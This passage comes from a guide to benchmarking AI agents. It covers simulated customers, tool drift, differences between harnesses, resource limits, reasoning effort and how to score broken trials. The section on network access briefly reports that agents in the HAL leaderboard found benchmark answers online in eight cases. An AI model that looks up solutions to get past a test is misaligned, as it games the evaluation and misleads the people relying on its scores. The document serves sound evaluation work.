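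In the runs discussed here, the model's weights stayed fixed and each stage began with a fresh agent, so the agent had no memories to lose. The worst result, −34.7%, occurred when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked with a growing number of helpers on tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The worst results for tools and skills were −5.3% and −4.0%. The paper's overview figure shows larger drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents.

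The −34.7% amounts to a loss of about one task, because Codex with helper agents passed only 4% to 5% of the 63 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, or about three. The result is a reason to retest an agent after adding helpers, but it's a poor estimate of how much a stronger agent would lose.

Other results from the same paper, however, show that a large set of tools doesn't lower scores by itself. On 454 office tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 passed 26.0% when it had only the tools listed as necessary for each task, and 30.2% when it had the whole catalogue. With the whole catalogue, it also used almost three times as many tokens (75.8 million compared with 27.2 million). A larger catalogue may offer another way to do a task when the listed way fails. The size of the skill library made no difference on office tasks, where Codex passed 18.9% either way.

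Ke and colleagues examined the tasks that a lead agent no longer passed after it was given additional, irrelevant helper agents. The lead agent has no tools of its own and has to delegate everything. In the tasks it no longer passed, it more often stopped calling helpers that had been part of its earlier successes than wasted time on the new ones. In these tasks, 25% of its delegation had changed, compared with 13% in tasks it still passed. A tester can check for this by comparing which helpers the agent called in its trajectories before and after the expansion.

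### Writing the customer's part

Many tasks also need a customer for the agent to talk to. Hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive, so most benchmarks of this kind simulate the customer. ThinkingBox is a good example because it publishes its full instructions for the simulator.

The customer's first message is fixed, and GPT-5.4-mini simulates the customer by writing each later reply. It receives the conversation so far, the agent's latest message and a block of facts about the customer. In a task about upgrading a shop membership, these facts are a name, an email address and the reason for wanting the upgrade. The model has no tools and no access to the agent's tool calls, the database or the hidden checks.

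Its instructions control what it may give away:

- It answers only what the agent has just asked, and volunteers nothing else.
- It copies names, numbers and dates exactly from its facts or from the conversation.
- If it knows only some of the details the agent wants, it gives those and asks about the rest. If it knows none, it replies "I don't know".
- If the agent asks it to do the agent's work, it declines.

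The first rule would keep the customer in the lamp task from naming the colour without being asked. Without the "I don't know" rule, a model playing a customer will tend to make up an order number when the agent demands one, and the agent will then search for an order that doesn't exist.

In the lamp trial, the simulated user ended the conversation. In ThinkingBox, only the agent can end the conversation, which otherwise stops after ten replies from the simulated user. The simulated user's wording varies a little at random, so the conversation differs slightly across 20 trials of a task.

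The simulated customer is easier to deal with than many real ones because it never misremembers its booking number, changes its mind or loses patience. Li and colleagues note these limits and say they tried no other simulator. Because the simulator, GPT-5.4-mini, belongs to the same family as one of the models under test, they can't rule out that the two work unusually well together.

### How simulated users go wrong

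The simulator may not follow its instructions, so Li and colleagues checked 19,390 of its replies. These came from 9,157 of 15,000 conversations with 15 different agents. In the other 39%, the simulated customer never wrote a second message, so there was no reply to check. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, judged every reply separately. They marked a reply as ungrounded if it contradicted the customer's facts or the conversation, or if it contained an unsupported claim that could affect the outcome. When the models disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds.

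The judge models marked 1,227 replies, or 6.33%, as ungrounded. Of the conversations with any replies, 9.8% had at least one marked ungrounded. Two people then reviewed 120 replies without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with all 60 "grounded" verdicts, but one confirmed only 32 of the 60 "ungrounded" verdicts and the other only 30. If about half of all the flags are wrong, the true rate is closer to 3%, plus any ungrounded replies the models missed.

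The rate of flagged replies depended heavily on the agent, from 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 19.20% with Mistral-Large-3 and 23.88% with GPT-5.2. The last two accounted for half of all flagged replies. The simulator and its instructions were the same throughout, so the difference must come largely from how the conversations went. Perhaps some agents ask for details that the customer's facts do not contain, which leads the simulator to invent them, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the same simulator can be less reliable with some agents than with others.

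The audit misses two kinds of error. Once the simulator has invented an order number, repeating it counts as grounded because the number is already in the conversation. The judges also didn't check whether the customer revealed facts too early. A customer who truthfully mentions the white lamp before the agent asks would pass the audit, even though that would defeat the purpose of the task. The audit also doesn't show how many trials failed because of a bad reply.

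Another way to check a simulated user is to replace it with a different model or a real person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did both with τ-bench's shop tasks. They found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. They also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. Compared with these real users, the simulated ones made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. An average over all tasks can hide these errors because they partly cancel out.

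A difference of 9 points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Before relying on a small lead, a tester can rerun part of the benchmark with a simulator from another company. If the two agents' ranking reverses, the lead depended as much on the simulator as on the agent. For a product meant for the public, it is also worth testing the agent in a few dozen conversations with real customers.

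### A replay test for tool drift

Suppose a company tests its agent on live tools on 1 September and gets 62%. By 1 December it has switched to a new model, and the score is 57%. The new model may be worse, or the tools may have changed. Replaying old tool calls helps distinguish the two, because the replay doesn't use a model.

On the first date, the tester saves the list of tools with their descriptions and input formats, picks about 50 calls from the trajectories and stores their arguments and results. The set should cover every important tool and include a few calls that ought to fail. On the second date, a short script fetches the tool list again, sends exactly the same calls and compares the results. It sends each call several times, so that a brief outage does not look like a lasting change. The differences might look like this:

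| Saved call | 1 September | 1 December | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price on 3 March 2025 | 41.20 | 41.20 | No change |
| Share price today | 44.10 | 39.75 | The market moved, which the grader must allow for |
| Search for "desk lamp" | 10 results | 5 results | Drift: the agent now sees less |
| `get_order` with `order_id` | The order | Error: unknown argument | Drift: the owner renamed the argument |

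Calls that change data need a test account or a copy of the system that the tester can reset, since replaying `refund_item` on a live shop would send a customer a second refund. Even a successful replay covers only the saved calls, and the new model may call tools that the old one never used.

The replay shows whether the tools changed, but not how much the change affected the score. The renamed argument may have no effect if the model reads the new description and adapts. To measure the effect, the company can run the old model again on the December tools, with the harness and the simulated user as they were in September. If the old model now scores 55%, the drift accounts for a loss of 7 points and the new model for a gain of 2, give or take the chance variation between runs, and the company would have been wrong to go back to the old model. If the old model is no longer available, the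 company can run the new one on the September tools instead, provided somebody kept a working copy.

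## Choosing the harness around the model

The company in the replay test kept its September harness because a new harness can change the score even when nothing else changes. Some studies find gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses running the same models, while others find that changing the harness alters the results about as much as rerunning the same test.

### What a harness decides

*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a harness as three procedures, C, U and T. Let sₜ be the situation at step t, which includes the conversation so far, the files and the remaining budget. At each step:

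- cₜ = C(sₜ): the harness puts together the text the model will read
- aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ): the model writes a response, which is partly random
- (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ): the harness carries out the action, collects the result oₜ and updates the situation.

The loop ends when T(sₜ) = 1. The model controls only the middle line, so two harnesses can show it different text in the same situation and handle the same response differently.

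In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three harnesses for coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent. All three give the model a shell, a tool that runs typed commands.

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shell, plus tools to read, edit and write files | Shell, plus tools to read, edit, write and search files | Shell only |
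| System prompt and tool definitions | 16,600 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
| When the history gets long | Condenses it | Drops old tool output and condenses the rest | Carries on until it no longer fits, then stops |
| When a response hits the length limit | Tells the model to continue | Does not continue the response | Did not happen in the tests |

Giving an agent more tools does not necessarily improve its score. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the shell in another, and in a third they installed a version a year older. Claude Opus 5 passed between 34 and 37 of 45 hard coding tasks in these tests, compared with 35 or 36 with the normal version.

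The history grows with every tool call, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, a harness can end the trial, shorten old tool results, or condense the earlier conversation (compaction). Shortening can remove something the model still needs. In the lamp trial, the item ID L-02 appears only in the result of `get_order`. If the harness drops that result, the model has to look the order up again or guess. The timing of compaction also varies. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code condensed the history at about 168,000 tokens with one model under the default setting, and at about 78,000 with two others for which they had changed the setting.

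Each response has a length limit, and a model can reach it while still reasoning, before it writes its next tool call. If the harness doesn't ask it to continue, the trial can end before the agent has done anything.

### Spreads of more than 20 points

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses with eight models on 106 tasks, including software repair, data analysis and office work. Every harness had the same files, time limit and grader, but kept its own prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying. Averaged over the models, the NanoBot harness scored 76.2 and the OpenClaw harness scored 52.4.

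These scores are not pass rates. The score for a task is

Score = Security × Completion × Process

where Security is 0 if the agent broke a security rule and 1 otherwise, and Completion measures how much of the task it did. Process is the average of three ratings from a judge model, for handling errors, choosing suitable tools and staying consistent. An agent that completes 80% of a task and gets an average rating of 0.75 therefore scores 60%. Completion alone was 81.6% for NanoBot and 60.0% for OpenClaw, so most of the gap remains without the ratings. Each average covers 848 trials, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for a difference of this size.

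The other large spread comes from coding. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from real problem reports on GitHub. The agent changes a project's code, and the grader runs the project's tests. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) selected 350 such tasks in eight programming languages and ran five harnesses with each of two models, once per task. The best and worst harnesses were 12.5 points apart with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash. For comparison, the best and worst of nine models in the same harness were 29.4 points apart.

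General-purpose harnesses such as OpenClaw need an adapter, software that connects them to the benchmark. SWE-bench accepts only a patch, a file that lists code changes in a fixed format, whereas OpenClaw normally ends with a message to the user. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw with two adapters and the same model, GLM 5.1. The minimal adapter asked the model to write the patch in its final message, and OpenClaw passed 19.1% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the agent edited the project's files directly, and the benchmark's software removed stray files such as session logs and produced the patch from the remaining changes. With this adapter, OpenClaw passed 73.4%.

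This 54.3-point difference is about twice the largest gap between harnesses, 27.4 points. Liu and Han conclude that such comparisons partly measure how well someone has connected each harness to the benchmark. The 19.1% result did not contribute to the 27.4-point gap, because the main comparison used full adapters. But each harness needed its own adapter code, and a weakness in that code would lower the harness's score just as a weakness in the harness itself would.

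Public leaderboards also show large gaps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. However, these were separate leaderboard submissions, not a controlled comparison.

### A harness swap compared with a rerun

Neither Harness-Bench nor Claw-SWE-Bench repeated its runs, so a difference between two harnesses running the same model may be partly due to chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs without changing anything to measure this chance variation. They then checked whether switching harnesses changed the results more than a rerun did.

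Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks checked by people. One group contained the 45 hardest tasks, which would each take a person more than an hour according to the benchmark's labels. Another contained 447 easier tasks, 445 of which the team could score. The agent could not use the internet during a trial. The table lists how many of the 45 hard tasks each model passed in each run.

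| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 27, 27 | 21, 20 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 21, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 19 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 18, 18 | 20, 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 11, 11 | 15, 13 |

No harness is best for every model. HY4-Preview passed five more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode in the first run, but in the second run it passed 24 tasks in all three harnesses. Averaged over the seven models, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 points ahead of OpenCode. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

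Liu and Han also counted flips, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. If b tasks pass only in the first run, c pass only in the second, and both runs cover the same n tasks, then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

On the 45 hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for both a rerun and a change of harness. Changing the model while keeping the harness flipped 26%.

A flip rate of 13% is about six tasks out of 45. If three of them change from fail to pass and three from pass to fail, the score stays the same. If all six change in the same direction, it moves by 13 points. Equal flip rates therefore don't prove that the harness has no effect on the score. Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one harness could reliably pass and another could not. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of harnesses passed a task in each of two runs. The same harness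 passed both times in five cases, and a different one passed each time in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce. Agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

The larger set of tasks gives more precise estimates of the differences between harnesses. Four models ran on it, giving 12 pairwise comparisons of harnesses. In eight of these, the 90% interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. On average, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were only 0.2 points apart, even though Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions are 20 times as long.

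Almost all of this evidence comes from coding tasks. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis questions, and again found no clear difference between the harnesses. But they ran only one model on those tasks, and none of these tests involved a customer or a written policy.

### When the harness did change the score

OpenCode produced both of the large exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, it passed 70.1% of the 445 scored tasks, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the 45 hard tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. Testing OpenCode with only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

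The response length limit probably explains part of the loss with Qwen. In 34 OpenCode trials, the model's last response hit the limit of 32,000 tokens, and 33 of these trials failed. In most of them, the agent had not changed any files. Claude Code reached its own limit in 52 trials, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended at the limit.

Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways. First, they reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed because of a cut-off response or without changing any files. The pass rate was 63.4% with Claude Code's instruction to continue and 58.5% without it. Second, they raised the token limit to 131,000 on 73 affected tasks, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials. Both changes are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance.

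Rerunning failed tasks can raise the pass rate even without a fix to the harness. OpenCode had failed all 41 tasks the first time, but it passed 58.5% of the new trials with no fix. If the team had rerun the failed tasks only with the new instruction, that instruction would have appeared to raise the pass rate from 0% to 63.4%, though nearly all of the gain would have been due to chance.

The effect of other settings can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B does before each answer, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses.

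### Small context windows

Managing the history matters most when it doesn't fit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this with a window of only 20,480 tokens. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions alone would leave fewer than 4,000 tokens of that for the work. Lewis used another harness, Yuj, in two versions. The plain version kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other version started to shorten old tool results when the prompt reached half the window, as follows:

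- The four newest results stay complete.
- Older results keep only their beginning and end.
- Each time a result's age doubles, counted in newer results, its maximum length halves.

In one trial, this shortened a tool result from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness kept the full text in its records but no longer passed it to the model. This version also detected when the model repeated a failed command or reread files without editing anything, and prompted it to try something else.

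In a small context window, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (25%) with the plain version and 72 (43%) with the other. The difference was close to zero with a window of 262,144 tokens. Three more models also did better with the same settings in the small window.

Lewis built the harness and chose its settings after earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on new kinds of tasks. The experiment also can't separate the effects of shorter tool results and warnings about repetition. The plain version stopped when it ran out of space, so the result is evidence that some way of managing the history is better than none, but it doesn't show that this one is better than ordinary compaction.

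An agent that runs out of space might have failed the task anyway. In one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent overflowed a 131,000-token window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other two harnesses also failed eight of those 11. A short customer-service task such as the lamp refund will rarely get near the limit, so compaction matters less there than in a test that runs for hours.

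### Cost

Changing the harness can change the cost even when it doesn't change the score. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each trial from its token usage and the provider's list price. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in the first run and 4 times as much in the second.

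The table below breaks down the first run with GLM-5.3-Flash. Each model call resends the history, so the total input is the number of steps times the average input per step.

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per trial | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Input tokens per step | 75,300 | 45,900 | 35,000 |
| Total input tokens per trial | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |
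| Cost per trial, in yuan | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

Over two runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode.

The harness with the shortest prompt does not always use the fewest tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per trial, while Claude Code took 104. The extra steps made mini-SWE-agent's history so long that it used more tokens in total, despite its shorter prompt.

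In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found an even larger gap on 50 command-line tasks. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harness Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Goose passed 48% of the tasks and OpenCode passed 50%. The two harnesses took a similar number of turns, so the difference in tokens must come mostly from the amount of text in each turn and from how the harnesses count tokens.

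### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

ShellBench tests work closer to that of an office or personal assistant than the coding benchmarks do. Its 100 tasks follow patterns in more than 10 million requests that people made to AI assistants. A judge model grades 90 of the tasks, and programs grade the other ten. In each of the 90, the agent gets a short request and a workspace of files that include emails, calendars, receipts and outdated records. The median workspace has 188 files. These 90 tasks have 721 yes-or-no criteria in total, and an agent passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria.

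In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that support its choice. The agent picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 trials but passed only 220. Another 518 trials failed solely because the answer did not name the required files. A harness that encourages the model to list its sources could therefore lead to much higher scores on this task, even if the agent did not pick the right restaurant more often.

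*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), the first version, published in November 2026, reports 53,100 trials with 12 models and five harnesses. For the 11 models that ran in every harness, the harness averages ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. The December version, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), reports 84,600 trials with 19 models. The harness averages for the 18 models that ran in every harness are again close together, but individual models' results vary much more between harnesses. The table gives pass rates in percent for some of these models.

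| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 38.1 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
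| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.1 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 19.6 |
| Average of 18 models | 44.73 | 43.00 | 42.96 | 42.35 | 42.23 |

Muse Wonder Full scored 17.9 points higher in Pi than in Claude Code. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points, some of which is chance. Each model had 900 trials in each harness, and about a third of the groups of three identical trials included both passes and failures. With that much inconsistency, the scores from five equally good harnesses would still differ by roughly 2.6 points from highest to lowest. Most of the 8.3 points must therefore have another cause, though not necessarily the harness alone, because the connection between model and harness also varied.

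ShellBench agrees with Liu and Han that no harness is much better on average, but it finds larger effects for individual models. The type of task may explain these larger effects, because everyday requests vary more than bug reports and the criteria are strict about what the answer contains. The judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, may also contribute. It was one of the models under test, and it agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the 278 criteria they checked.

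*Harness-Bench* found that weaker models depend more on the harness, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). ShellBench does not show this pattern in percentage points, since the median gap between harnesses was 9.6 points for the five highest-scoring models and 6.2 for the five lowest.

The OpenClaw Foundation, which makes OpenClaw, publishes ShellBench, and several of the paper's authors maintain OpenClaw. OpenClaw came third of five, so the benchmark does not obviously favour it. However, OpenClaw was within 2 points of the best harness in ShellBench, while it finished last by a wide margin in Harness-Bench. The two benchmarks used different tasks and software versions, which may explain some of the difference, but OpenClaw's makers also know best how to set it up.

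### One common harness or each model's own

A tester comparing models can run them all in the same harness or run each in its developer's own harness. The second option seems fairer, because developers can adjust their models and harnesses to each other. Liu and Han mention earlier work in which models trained further on trajectories from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

Tests of commercial models find little or no average advantage from running a model in its developer's own harness. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran 80 private coding tasks with each of two models. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, which works with models from many companies. GPT-5.5 passed 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. For Opus, the better harness may depend on the type of task. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than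 deepagents on repairs to existing software but 23.7 points higher on programming-contest problems. However, there were only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results.

ShellBench allows a similar comparison for three Anthropic models in Claude Code and five OpenAI models in Codex. The eight models' average score in their own developer's harness was within 0.1 points of their average in Pi, a third-party harness. But all eight scored higher in their own developer's harness than in the rival's, by 0.2 to 10.4 points. All five OpenAI models had their lowest scores in Claude Code.

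The choice of harness can decide which model comes first. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 beat every other model by at least 6 points. In Codex, it came fourth, behind GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol. A benchmark that ran every model in Claude Code would still give Anthropic's model an advantage, even though the harness was the same for all of them.

Changing the harness does not always change how models rank. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave three models 36 long research and engineering tasks in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each model's own harness. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code ranked first, second and third in all three setups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, but it was also 0.046 higher in OpenCode, so most of the gain came from leaving Claude Code rather than from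 using its own developer's software.

The right choice depends on what the buyer or reader will do with the score:

- **A company building its own agent** should test every model in the harness it plans to use. The shop in the lamp example needs to know which model works best with its own prompt and refund tools, and a score from Codex or Claude Code won't tell it that.
- **A company buying a finished agent** should test each product as sold, with the developer's own harness. The result applies to the product, and the company should not credit the whole difference to the model.
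- **A benchmark that ranks models** should use a common harness that none of the competing developers makes. It should repeat at least the leading models in a second harness, because a lead that disappears there belongs to the pairing of model and harness.
- **A test of a new harness** should keep the model fixed, include a rerun of the old harness, and cover every model that the company intends to use with it.

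Testers should also check that a common harness works properly with each model. Before the full run, they can try about 20 tasks per model and look for cut-off responses, full context windows and tool calls that the harness could not read. If one model has many of these problems and the others have none, testers should find out why before treating its score as a measure of the model. The cause may be a setting they can correct, or it may be part of how the harness works, in which case users will run into it too.

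## Fixing and disclosing the run conditions

Two testers can use the same model, harness and tasks and still get different scores if one gives the agent more memory, more time or a faster connection to the model. Settings like these are the run conditions, and they can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### Memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began after the company found that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed from those on the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test machines.

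Each task runs in a container, an isolated workspace with its own share of memory and processor time. The system reserves a set amount of memory for the container and kills it if its memory use reaches a separately set limit. Terminal-Bench recommends one amount of memory per task, and Anthropic had used that amount as both the reservation and the limit, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. The official leaderboard ran on a system that allowed such spikes.

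Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Trials with infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, which could be chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

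Up to 3x, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the score barely changed because most of the trials that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway.

Beyond 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer hit an error had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest came from agents doing things the tighter limit had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running memory-heavy test suites.

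In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the usual data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The limit therefore affects both the scores and which model does better.

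Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit above the reserved amount, but close enough to it that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. A limit of three times the reserved amount met that condition on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten trials each. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points until they know that the settings matched.

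An agent that uses a tool to refund lamp purchases needs little memory of its own, since the work happens on the shop's servers. Limits on time and steps matter more in that kind of test than limits on memory.

### Limits on time, steps and tokens

In the lamp trial, the model wrote four responses: it looked up the order, asked which lamp had broken, made the refund and told the customer. If the limit were three responses, the trial would end with the right refund in the database, but the model would not have told the customer about it, and the grader would fail the trial.

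When a test has a time limit, the score also depends on the speed of the service that runs the model. If each step takes 40 seconds, an agent can take 45 steps in half an hour. If the provider is busy and each step takes 100 seconds, the agent can take only 18. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day and suspects that changes in service speed are the cause, but it has not measured the effect.

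Benchmark builders have also set limits that were too tight. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault in those tasks, including budgets too small for valid solutions. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench reset the memory, processor and time allowances using Anthropic's method and gave every task eight hours. The leading models now rarely run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the length limit.

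Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the time limit or the response limit in its leaderboard run, which used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers think a setting that allows responses of up to 128,000 tokens might have helped, but they had not turned it on, so some of Sonnet 5's failures may come from that choice.

A report that states a token budget should also state which tokens count toward it. According to the summary *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 1 million tokens per task and up to 32,000 per response. When GLM-5.3-Flash ran in Claude Code, it used 6.6 million input tokens per trial, most of them earlier text sent again. A budget of 1 million tokens would stop such a trial long before the end if it counted the repeated text, but the trial might finish well within the budget if only new text counted.

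### Reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before responding. More reasoning costs more, and Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also improves scores, as part of a much larger comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

Their leaderboard, HAL, is based at Princeton and runs different agents under common conditions. A developer connects an agent through one simple function. HAL's software then starts hundreds of virtual machines, runs the tasks in parallel, and records every model call and its cost. The first release covered 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and cost about $40,000. By October 2026 the data had grown to 29,923 trials with 54 models and 13 harnesses, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), although many combinations of model, harness and benchmark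 are still missing.

The team compared two effort settings for each of four models. Three Claude models ran with no reasoning and with high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini ran with low and high effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but this overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Chance could also explain the count, since if effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, at least 21 of 36 would go that way about one time in five. The result is a good reason not to assume that more effort helps, but it is only weak evidence that more effort lowers accuracy.

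These were also 2025 models, and "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning for the Claude models. More thinking did raise accuracy on coding tasks for the newer Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises Anthropic's system card for the model (the technical report published with it).

A model that reasons for longer uses up its time and tokens sooner. If a tester raises the reasoning effort without raising the time and token limits, the score may fall just because more trials hit those limits. The tester can check for this by counting how many trials hit a limit at each effort setting.

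Effort settings such as "low" and "high" are a poor guide to what a model did. Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not publish the number of tokens behind each setting, and Epoch AI notes that some harnesses set or change the effort in ways a tester can't see or correct. The number of tokens used and the cost are more informative. On one science benchmark in HAL, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The most expensive model to run was among the best choices for its price on only one of HAL's nine benchmarks.

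### Network access and hosted models

With an open network, an agent can install the software it needs, but it can also find the answers online. Agents in HAL did this in eight cases, and Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions were public. Tasks can also break when the software they download changes, which is why some of the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 were necessary. Closing the network prevents both problems, but it penalises agents that start by installing a package. A compromise is to provide a fixed copy of the common packages and block everything else.

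The model usually runs on an outside provider's computers. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. Services that pass requests to several providers may also supply different quantizations of a model, which are versions that store its weights at lower precision to save memory. Two testers who request "DeepSeek V3" may therefore get different models.

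Interface changes are easier to spot because they tend to break harnesses. When OpenAI removed one setting from the interface for o3 and o4-mini, several harnesses in HAL stopped working.

A tester can reduce the risk by choosing one provider, requesting a dated model version where one exists, and recording the dates of the run. The tester can also run the same 20 or so tasks several times at the start and again at the end. A large drop in the score is a reason to investigate, but a few changed results mean little because even an unchanged model does not always produce the same text.

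### Trials that break

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It passes 60 and fails 30, and the other 10 end in infrastructure errors. The score is 60% if errors count as failures and 66.7% (60/90) if the tester excludes them.

Excluding the ten broken trials assumes that they would have passed at the same rate as the other 90. Anthropic's study gives reason to doubt this, since most of the trials that crashed under its strict limit would have failed anyway. Without more information, the tester knows only that the score would have been between 60%, if none of the ten had passed, and 70%, if all had.

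The rule can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose a second agent passes 64 tasks, fails 36 and has no errors, so it scores 64% under either rule. It beats the first agent by 4 points if errors count as failures and loses by 2.7 points if they don't.

The cause of the error should settle how to treat it:

- **The provider or the test machine failed.** The tester should rerun the trial under the same conditions, up to a number of attempts fixed in advance.
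- **The agent ran out of time, tokens or memory.** This is a failure if the limits were reasonable and the same for every agent. If many trials end this way, the limits need checking first.
- **The model refused.** The customer gets nothing, so this is a failure for anyone choosing a product. A separate count helps readers who want to know what the model could have done.
- **The task breaks for every agent.** The tester should remove it from all the scores, not just from one agent's.

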